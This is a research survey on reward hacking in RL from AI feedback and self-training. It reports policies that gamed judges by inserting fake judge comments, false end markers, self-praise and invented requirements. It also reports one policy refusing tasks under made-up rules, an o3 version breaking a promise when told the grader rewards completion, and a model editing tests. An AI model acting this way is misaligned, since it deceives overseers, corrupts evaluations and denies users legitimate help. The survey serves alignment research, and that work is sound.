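*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, describes a model learning to exploit a fixed judge. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on competition-style mathematics. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether a solution's final answer was correct, without seeing the reference answer. The reward was the share of favourable votes. It kept rising while accuracy peaked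 at 72.6% and then fell. When the policy trained with an answer checker instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

The policy learned to use authoritative language, take shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also learned to insert fake comments from the judge or another participant. These appeared in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its parameters never changed.

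What the policy learned from the judge also carried over unusually well to new problems. The gap in reward between training problems and unseen ones was much smaller with the judge than with the checker. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge's weakness may work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some.

### Which exploit takes hold first

A judge can have many weaknesses that a policy never finds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge and studies how easily a policy can discover and exploit each one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines whether a developer can predict the first exploit from weaknesses that real judges already have.

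They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including stray symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and text posing as a system message. The judges were pointwise. Each compared the policy's final answer with the correct one and did not read the reasoning, unless the output had no marked answer, in which case it received the end of the output. For each kind of empty answer, the researchers measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The second quantity is the judge's *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts, for that pattern. The product of the two is the pattern's *exposure*. Multiplied by the number of outputs per update, it gives the expected number of rewards the pattern earns in each update:

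$$\text{rewards per update} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here p is the pattern's frequency, and N was 256. For example, a pattern that makes up 4% of outputs and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per update. One that makes up 1% and fools it 90% of the time earns only 2.3, although the judge is more vulnerable to it.

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced such patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 sampled responses). The researchers therefore seeded them before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the empty patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and all the patterns together made up about a quarter. The researchers created three starting policies and rotated these percentages among them, so that each pattern was rare in one and common in another.

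In 12 of the 36 main training runs, at least one pattern took hold, meaning its share of successful exploits on test problems rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in 6 runs and the one the policy produced most often in 2. In 5 runs, it was neither.

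Six further runs used only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each run, either the judge's acceptance rate or the policy's frequency, taken alone, predicted the wrong pattern. Exposure, recorded before training, correctly predicted which pattern the policy would learn to exploit in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when this would happen, since doubling the exposure about halved the time it took.

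Because of the seeding, these results show which exploit comes to dominate once the policy produces several, but not how often a policy would start producing them on its own. The three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation within 300 updates. Larger policies may also find exploits outside the 14 kinds.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how easily it could be exploited. A judge fine-tuned to verify mathematical answers was more accurate than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a stray symbol as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

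Blocking a known exploit did not help for long either. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, a different pattern took hold only 10 updates later than the first had in one run and 20 updates later in the other.

### Why only hard prompts were affected

Every case of exploitation came from training on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None came from easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's advantage formula helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs in a group, each accepted output gets

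$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The factor 7/8 appears because this version divides by a slightly larger estimate of the standard deviation than the earlier one. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easier ones. The advantage of an accepted output is 1.87 at q = 0.2 and 0.69 at q = 0.65, so an accepted exploit has a much larger effect when few other outputs succeed.

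The judge also rejects some exploits, which then get a negative advantage. Averaging over both outcomes, and leaving out the constant, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A] \approx \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

An exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an expected advantage of +1.0 at q = 0.2 and about −0.1 at q = 0.65. On easier problems, the judge accepts ordinary attempts at least as often, so training does not favour the exploit. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect on hard problems. One pattern that was expected to take hold next, based on its exposure, never did, and the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the policy's average output (30% against 26%).

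The same formula explains why the first exploit may not last. Once a pattern with 60% acceptance fills most groups, q approaches 0.6, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern later replaced the first. Exposure in the starting policy does not predict these replacements.

With a pairwise judge, the average win rate within a group is 1/2 on easy and hard problems alike, so a rare success does not get a larger advantage just because the problem is hard. To get a positive advantage, an exploit would have to beat the policy's other traces more than half the time. That is probably easiest on hard problems, where the genuine attempts are poor, but these experiments did not test it. A stray symbol might fool a judge that sees it alone and still lose to any genuine attempt. In the routed design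 of Zhou and colleagues, an exploit without a correct answer could earn a reward only when every answer in the group was wrong.

### Better judges and deeper exploitation

Other exploits look like ordinary solutions. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, in 12 policy-judge pairings. Each judge was given a problem and one solution, with no reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probability the judge gave to "yes" over "no". The judges wrote no analysis before answering.

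No pairing raised mean accuracy on unseen problems by more than four percentage points at any point in training. These results are for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Correct scored above wrong | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, updates 101–150 | Policy's accuracy after 150 updates |
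|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Wang repeated the training with a reward based on correct answers instead of the judge's verdict. This control raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is consistent with no gain, so its failure to improve under the judges may come from the short training recipe. The recipe does not explain the falls to 9% and 2%, because the control produced no similar drop.

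Accuracy on the training attempts rose early on in 11 of the 12 pairings, which could have misled a developer. In the four pairings that Wang examined, the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer that was already its most likely one. When it always chose the most probable next token, its accuracy barely changed.

The better a judge was at separating correct from wrong solutions before training, the less deeply the policy exploited it. Depth here means how much of the remaining room for error the policy used up:

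$$h = \frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{late}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{start}}}{1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{start}}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge in the table, this is about (0.47 − 0.16)/0.84 = 0.37. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between judge quality and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less. Across families, size alone did not reliably predict depth, which was 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

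It is less clear what determines how quickly a policy learns to exploit its judge. Two comparisons chosen in advance went against the theory that a judge takes longer to exploit when it is much more capable than the policy. In both, exploitation came sooner in the pairing with the larger capability gap, in one case 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality.

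The study is small in other ways too. No judge had more than 8 billion parameters, each pairing had two to four runs of 150 to 250 updates, and all the problems came from one collection. Judges that reason before answering might do better.

The accepted errors were often simple. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted this solution. A pairwise judge with the correct answer in its prompt would probably notice the wrong total.

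### Judges that reason, and policies that fool them

The most detailed evidence on judges that reason comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale. The study used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to label about 164,000 training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges, and later to grade the policies trained on those judges' scores. The tasks were general instructions with no automatic way to check the answers, and the policies answered without writing out reasoning first.

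In the main experiments, the judges were pointwise and scored each response from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately. Others first wrote an analysis, which they had learned to do by imitating the stronger model's reasoning and then by reinforcement learning.

The non-reasoning judges produced the usual pattern. Most policies eventually earned the judge's maximum score of 9, while the stronger model's grades rose and then fell sharply. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both the judge's scores and the stronger model's grades rose. The stronger model's grades improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster.

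When the researchers read the responses, they found that the improvement was not real. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse the task, citing a rule it had invented to forbid that particular request. It then marked the response as finished and added an assessment praising the refusal. All 100 responses the researchers inspected used this strategy. The stronger model kept accepting the strategy even after the researchers rewrote the grading prompt to target it.

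The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two other models did not do as well there.

A judge's agreement with the stronger model on a fixed test set did not predict any of this. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, but training against them produced very different policies. A fixed test covers only responses that other models have already written, not the new, high-scoring ones that a policy finds during training.

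How the reasoning judges were trained probably matters. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the judges still reached agreement scores of 85.1 and 86.0, but the stronger model's grades of the policies trained with them fell, as they had with the non-reasoning judges. Judges that imitate a model's reasoning may also acquire its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the judge also fools the model. That model's grade was therefore a poor *held-out check*, a measure of true quality kept entirely separate from the reward.

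### What rubrics, size and a KL penalty did not fix

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to protect the non-reasoning judges. Larger judges delayed reward hacking and let quality peak higher, but by the end of training the policies had exploited judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Giving the largest judge rubrics that the stronger model wrote for each instruction raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still exploited it.

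They also tried GRPO's original KL penalty, which discourages the policy from straying from the starting model. It did not prevent reward hacking at any of the four strengths they tested, perhaps because an exploit may need only a small change in the policy's behaviour. They tested the penalty only with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and one policy.

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three frontier models to compare a medical model before and after rubric-based training. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it was not.

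Adding a critic worked better for Kenton and colleagues. They also trained the same policy to argue that a solution was wrong, and gave its critique to the unchanged pointwise judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, two points higher than without the critic, and mostly held up as training continued. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

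### Does comparing pairs help?

Liu and colleagues also trained with pairwise judges, using the win rate within a group as the reward. The non-reasoning judge was 90.0% accurate against the stronger model's labels, and the reasoning judge was 94.8% accurate. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so they ran it on a smaller scale. They tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

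Again, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge exploited it and its scores from the stronger model fell, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with both its judge and the stronger model. The latter policy reached 90.8% on the benchmark's creative-writing section. On the hard prompts it scored 86.2%, just below OpenAI's o3, whereas the policy trained with the smaller pointwise judge had scored 39.1%.

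Again, the scores came from manipulation. The policy wrote false end markers, praised its own response, and added requirements that its response met but the user had never stated. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and marked down the other response for ignoring them. This tactic works especially well in pairwise judging, because the policy can win by making the other response look worse.

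Kenton and colleagues hoped that comparison would make a judge harder to fool, since a correct solution might expose the error in a wrong one. In a preliminary test on mathematics, they showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited a pointwise judge that made the same number of judgments. Comparison trained the policy toward the judge's preferences more efficiently, but those preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

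Some evidence from image generation points the other way. *Pref-GRPO* converted one model's scores for the images in a group into win rates. Training on the win rates greatly reduced a drift toward dark images that appeared when the scores themselves were the reward. The scoring model was the same both times, so the form of the reward must have caused the improvement. However, the model scored each image separately, so one image could not affect another's score. The benefit may therefore come from ranking the outputs, while showing a judge two texts at once gives the policy a new way to manipulate it.

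These pairwise experiments all differ somewhat from the training of reasoning models described earlier. Their judges did not have the correct answer, and no answer checker limited the effect of a verdict. Giving the judge the correct answer and using a checker should both make crude exploits less effective. These safeguards protect least when every answer in a group is correct, because the reward then depends entirely on how the judge scores the reasoning.

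### Learning to side with the grader

The exploits described so far are patterns that the policy found by chance and then repeated. A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

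A model that serves its users behaves like one that serves its grader when the users and the grader prefer the same behaviour. The researchers therefore created a conflict by fine-tuning one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the company's leadership wants the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy then follows its supposed grader, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the leadership's do.

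In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could behave very honestly, but mainly when it believed honesty earned the reward. Across 14 coding tests, later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Behavior changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leadership.

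Training a model to exploit one grader can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. When choosing between two coding styles, this model shifted an average of 86 percentage points toward the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model had probably learned more than that one trick.

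The o3 results come from a single training run, and the grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, not a pointwise or pairwise judge of reasoning. The results therefore do not show that training on a judge's comparisons would have the same effect. But working out what is rewarded can increase a model's reward with any grader, so a similar tendency is plausible. That tendency would make exploits harder to predict from exposure, because a model that thinks about its judge could try something it had almost never produced before.

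Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. More generally, rewarding reasoning traces for how they look to a judge may make them less informative to people who rely on them for oversight.

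## Drift when a model is trained on its own judgements

In many self-improvement methods, the same model writes the traces and judges them. This requires no second model or labelled answers, but it makes it harder to notice *drift*, the gradual movement of the policy or the judge away from the intended standard.

### One model in both roles

A model that judges its own work tends to miss errors that come from its own misconceptions. Suppose a model has learned, wrongly, that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut restores the original price. It will use this step in its solutions and will probably accept it when judging them. A separate judge is less likely to have the same misconception.

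When a model rewards a mistake in its own answers, the update makes that mistake more common in the next round. An answer checker would withhold the reward whenever the mistake led to a wrong answer, but a self-judging loop has no such outside check. If the judge is the current version of the policy, its verdicts change as well. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares this arrangement with a frozen judge and hypothesises that the frozen judge gives more stable training because its standard does not change.

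Such loops can improve a model for a while before they harm it. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop called R-Zero for 15 rounds. One model writes questions, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Four common warning signs, including the spread of the rewards and the variety of the text, fluctuated without indicating trouble. A measure of how much each round's data differed from the previous round's was more useful because it reached zero in round 3, six rounds before the decline began.

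### Why a win rate against a former self misses the problem

If the judge mistakes a convincing error for a correct answer, it does so for the policy and the snapshot alike. Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each answer, an accepted answer beats a rejected one, and all other pairs tie. If the judge accepts a share $p_{\text{new}}$ of the current policy's answers and $p_{\text{old}}$ of the snapshot's, the policy's win rate is

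$$W = \frac12 + \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{2}$$

This formula does not include accuracy. If acceptance rises from 0.716 to 0.938, the policy wins 61% of comparisons with its earlier version. If accuracy meanwhile falls from 0.209 to 0.202, the win rate would be 49.7% if an answer checker scored the same comparisons.

Replacing the baseline with a newer snapshot of the policy resets the win rate to one half but doesn't change the judge's standard. Comparing the policy with its first version can reveal cycling between versions, but not an error that the judge consistently fails to detect.

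### More convincing, not more correct

The acceptance and accuracy figures above come from an experiment in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). The experiment measured how far a model's verdicts on its own answers can depart from the truth, but it did not use pairwise comparisons.

In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B answered 128 training questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, four times each. It then scored every answer from 0 to 1, using a different prompt and without seeing the correct answer. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Training paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and made the accepted ones more likely.

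The policy had to return only a final answer and a short trace, with its usual extended reasoning switched off. This deliberately kept accuracy low so that the judge would have many wrong answers to accept or reject. As a held-out check, Zhou compared the model's final answers on 1,319 test questions with the known solutions, which the judge never saw.

Averaged over three runs, the share of its own answers that the model judged correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its actual accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

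The acceptance rate combines two kinds of answer. If a is the policy's accuracy, TPR the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and FPR the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{acceptance} = a \times \text{TPR} + (1-a) \times \text{FPR}$$

Before training, this gives

$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

So 72% of the answers the judge accepted were already wrong. In one of the three runs, the false-positive rate then rose to 0.906 while the true-positive rate stayed at about 0.965. Nearly all the increase in acceptance therefore came from wrong answers.

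When Zhou used the original, frozen judge on a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The answers themselves must therefore have changed, rather than the judge simply becoming more lenient. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, but contained arithmetic errors.

Zhou also repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers. The gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, which shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 0.03 in this control, so the short training without extended reasoning had little chance of improving accuracy under any reward.

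### How large the gap can become

Subtracting accuracy from the acceptance rate gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \le 1-a$$

The inequality holds because the false-positive rate is at most 1 and the second term only reduces the gap. It is a simple bound, since a judge cannot accept more than all the answers, but it shows that a policy with low accuracy has the most room for drift. Zhou calculates the bound from accuracy before training, which hardly changed:

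| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

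The gap is much smaller with normal reasoning, but mainly because the policy gave few wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of them. Accuracy can also be low with normal reasoning if the task is hard enough. On recent programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B was right 30% of the time with its reasoning switched on, and the judge's acceptance rate for its answers was already 0.275 above its accuracy before any training.

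This kind of drift does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63 in three runs but did not grow in the other two.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

Judges from other model families might catch errors that the policy's own judge overlooks. Zhou had several of them score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers in one of the runs. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

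| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the same model) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

The other judges also accepted wrong answers more often after training, even though training had never used their verdicts. If the panel's three judges made mistakes independently, all three would accept a wrong answer 47% of the time after training (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). They did so 55% of the time.

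Zhou explains this by assuming that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. Independent judges with that error rate would be unanimous on 12.5% of wrong answers, but these judges are unanimous on

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.9^3 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1^3 \approx 36.5\%$$

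If training makes all the wrong answers look plausible, this doubles to 73%. Requiring a majority vote instead of unanimity does not solve the problem, because plausible errors get more acceptances from every judge at once.

Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted unanimously from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that played no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

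### Making the judge answer first

The judge's original prompt already told it to solve the problem independently. Zhou added an instruction to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in the 128-question sample. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's answer.

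A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate:

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{judge's accuracy}$$

The judge solved 93% of the problems when it could not see the policy's answer, so the rate should be at most 0.07 if the judge works independently when told to recompute. The actual rate was 0.719, about ten times as high, which means that seeing the policy's answer influenced the judge's own solution.

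The remedy also worked as a training reward. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

It worked well partly because the judge was far more accurate than the policy. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but 21% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. When both roles allow the same reasoning, the judge is more likely to repeat the policy's mistakes. Answering first can even make a weak judge worse. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each programming problem and measured the gap between how often the judge accepted its pick and how often the pick passed the tests. Answering first cut this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.588 to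 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Exact matching also requires a single answer that a program can compare. Essays, research reports and travel plans have many acceptable versions, so the policy's version can differ from the judge's and still be good. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests in advance, but leaves this for future work. Even in mathematics, exact matching cannot rank two traces that reach the same correct answer.

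### When checking is easier than solving

Self-judging has worked better on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Simonds and Lopez tested their method, RLSR, on tasks including Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression can take a long search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, Qwen2.5 7B. It received only the final answer, so the policy's commentary could not affect its judgement.

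Simonds and Lopez tried four prompts for the judge. With the three less explicit ones, the policy found ways to earn rewards for wrong answers. With the most explicit one, training closely followed a run that used a formal checker, and both runs improved by about 20% over the starting model. But they used a formal checker to identify the failing prompts, and a developer without one would have found it harder to choose among them.

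Their judge was less reliable on integrals. Its false-positive and false-negative rates were about 10%, and the false-positive rate gradually rose, but the policy still improved. In a further experiment, the model trained on synthetic integration problems and judged its own solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam for an MIT integration contest, an 8% improvement over the starting model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the difference means little. Progress then levelled off, which Simonds and Lopez attribute to the frozen judge.

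He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also had models judge their own Countdown solutions. The judge's accuracy dropped after about 200 updates as the policy began to exploit it, then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and succeeded with both judging prompts. The base model of the same size succeeded with only one, so having solutions that are easy to check helps only if the judge checks them.

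### Using agreement as the reward

A model can also provide its own reward without writing verdicts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each problem 32 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Attempts that gave this answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The method relies on a model's most common answer being right more often than a single attempt.

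At first, training on the model's own judgements worked about as well as training with correct answers. On two of the three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about the same level as with correct answers, roughly double the starting model's. On the third and hardest set, DAPO's collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

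He and colleagues explain the early part of this process. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and other wrong answers 25% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, after five rounds the model gives that wrong answer 96% of the time and the correct one under 3%. If the correct answer had started at 40%, it would have ended at 96%. Training makes the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, so it helps only where that answer is right.

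A related reward is the model's own confidence. In one experiment, a model was trained with this reward on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

This account treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why a model would give every problem the same answer. The number of problems turns out to matter. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 updates on sets of different sizes and found that training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on shared parameters. In a simple model with N problems and two possible answers, let $z_i$ measure how strongly the policy prefers one answer to problem i. It changes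 at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

Here F is the push toward the currently more common answer, ⟨F⟩ is its average over all problems, η is the update size, and λ is how strongly the problems share parameters.

The first term lets the model settle on a separate answer for each problem. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem makes up a smaller share of the training data. The second term pushes the model toward the same answer on every problem and does not shrink. If the model favours each answer on half the problems, the average push is zero, but a small imbalance grows while the model is still undecided on most problems. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on each one, so the imbalance has more time to dominate. Models that start out less certain are also more vulnerable to this drift.

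In a small neural network, removing the shared component prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, Ding's formula was no better at predicting which runs would collapse than guessing that all of them would.

### What separates success from failure

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites research that found that lasting self-play requires control over which data enter training and a reward tied to reality. In Countdown, the arithmetic provides that tie. With majority voting, the reward is tied to reality only because the model's common answers tend to be correct, and training can weaken that tendency.

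Strong agreement among a model's attempts does not guarantee that their shared answer is correct. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a method for questions about videos, compared majority votes with labels computed by a program for 7,420 groups of eight attempts. The majority was wrong in 52.5% of groups, and in 14.8% all eight attempts chose the same wrong option. A filter that keeps only questions with strong agreement would keep these unanimous errors.

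Harder questions can also make the labels less reliable as training continues. In *VisPlay* (2025), a model writes its own questions about images. Its accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%, but the estimated accuracy of the labels fell from 72% to 61% as the questions became harder. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), training began with easy problems, and the labels became more accurate over three rounds.

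Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid the collapse, including stopping early and training on easier problems. Stopping early preserved most of the gains, and a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to tell when to stop. Training on the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse and performed about as well as training on the full set with real answers. A model can find the easiest problems without labels by selecting those where its attempts agree most often.

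The third method collected the majority answers once, from the starting model, and used them as fixed labels. This made training much more stable and about as effective. The labels still contain the starting model's errors, but the policy can no longer earn a reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

He and colleagues trained a model on a small set of 32 problems, using its own majority answers as labels. Almost all of these labels were wrong, but the model's scores on two sets of competition problems still rose. The model may have learned something general, such as a more consistent way of working, while memorising only a few wrong answers. An improvement under self-training is therefore weak evidence that the self-assigned labels were correct.

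### Does self-training add new abilities?

Self-judging raises the question of where any improvement could come from, since no new information about the right answers enters the loop. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that training on a model's own judgments can't create information but can make existing knowledge easier to use. They call this *sharpening*. If $r_{\text{self}}(y)$ is the model's own score for a response y, a sharpened model writes the response with the highest score:

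$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y)$$

One such score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. This is easy to calculate, but finding the response with the highest probability can be extremely hard. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each problem and kept the most probable one, which often worked better than choosing the most probable token at every step. Training can teach a model to produce such responses without the extra sampling.

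Sharpening by filtering can't find a good response that the model almost never writes, although in the theory a reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores can partly overcome this. Sharpening also works only if the model's own score favours good responses. The convincing errors in Zhou's experiment show what can happen when it doesn't.

To test whether training adds abilities, researchers compare how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance is

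$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while the trained model has an 80% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 48% to 5%, but with 64 attempts, the starting model leads by 96% to 60%. Training has made the model far more reliable, but it has not made any new problem solvable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) calls such a gain in reliability efficiency improvement and reserves "capability expansion" for solving problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts.

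Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found this kind of crossover. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote small programs to transform text and trained on the ones that passed an exact check. In all four training runs, the trained model solved more tasks in eight attempts, but the starting model solved more in 64. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model solved only after training. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, but its average success rate was already 23.5%, so these problems were not at the edge of its ability.

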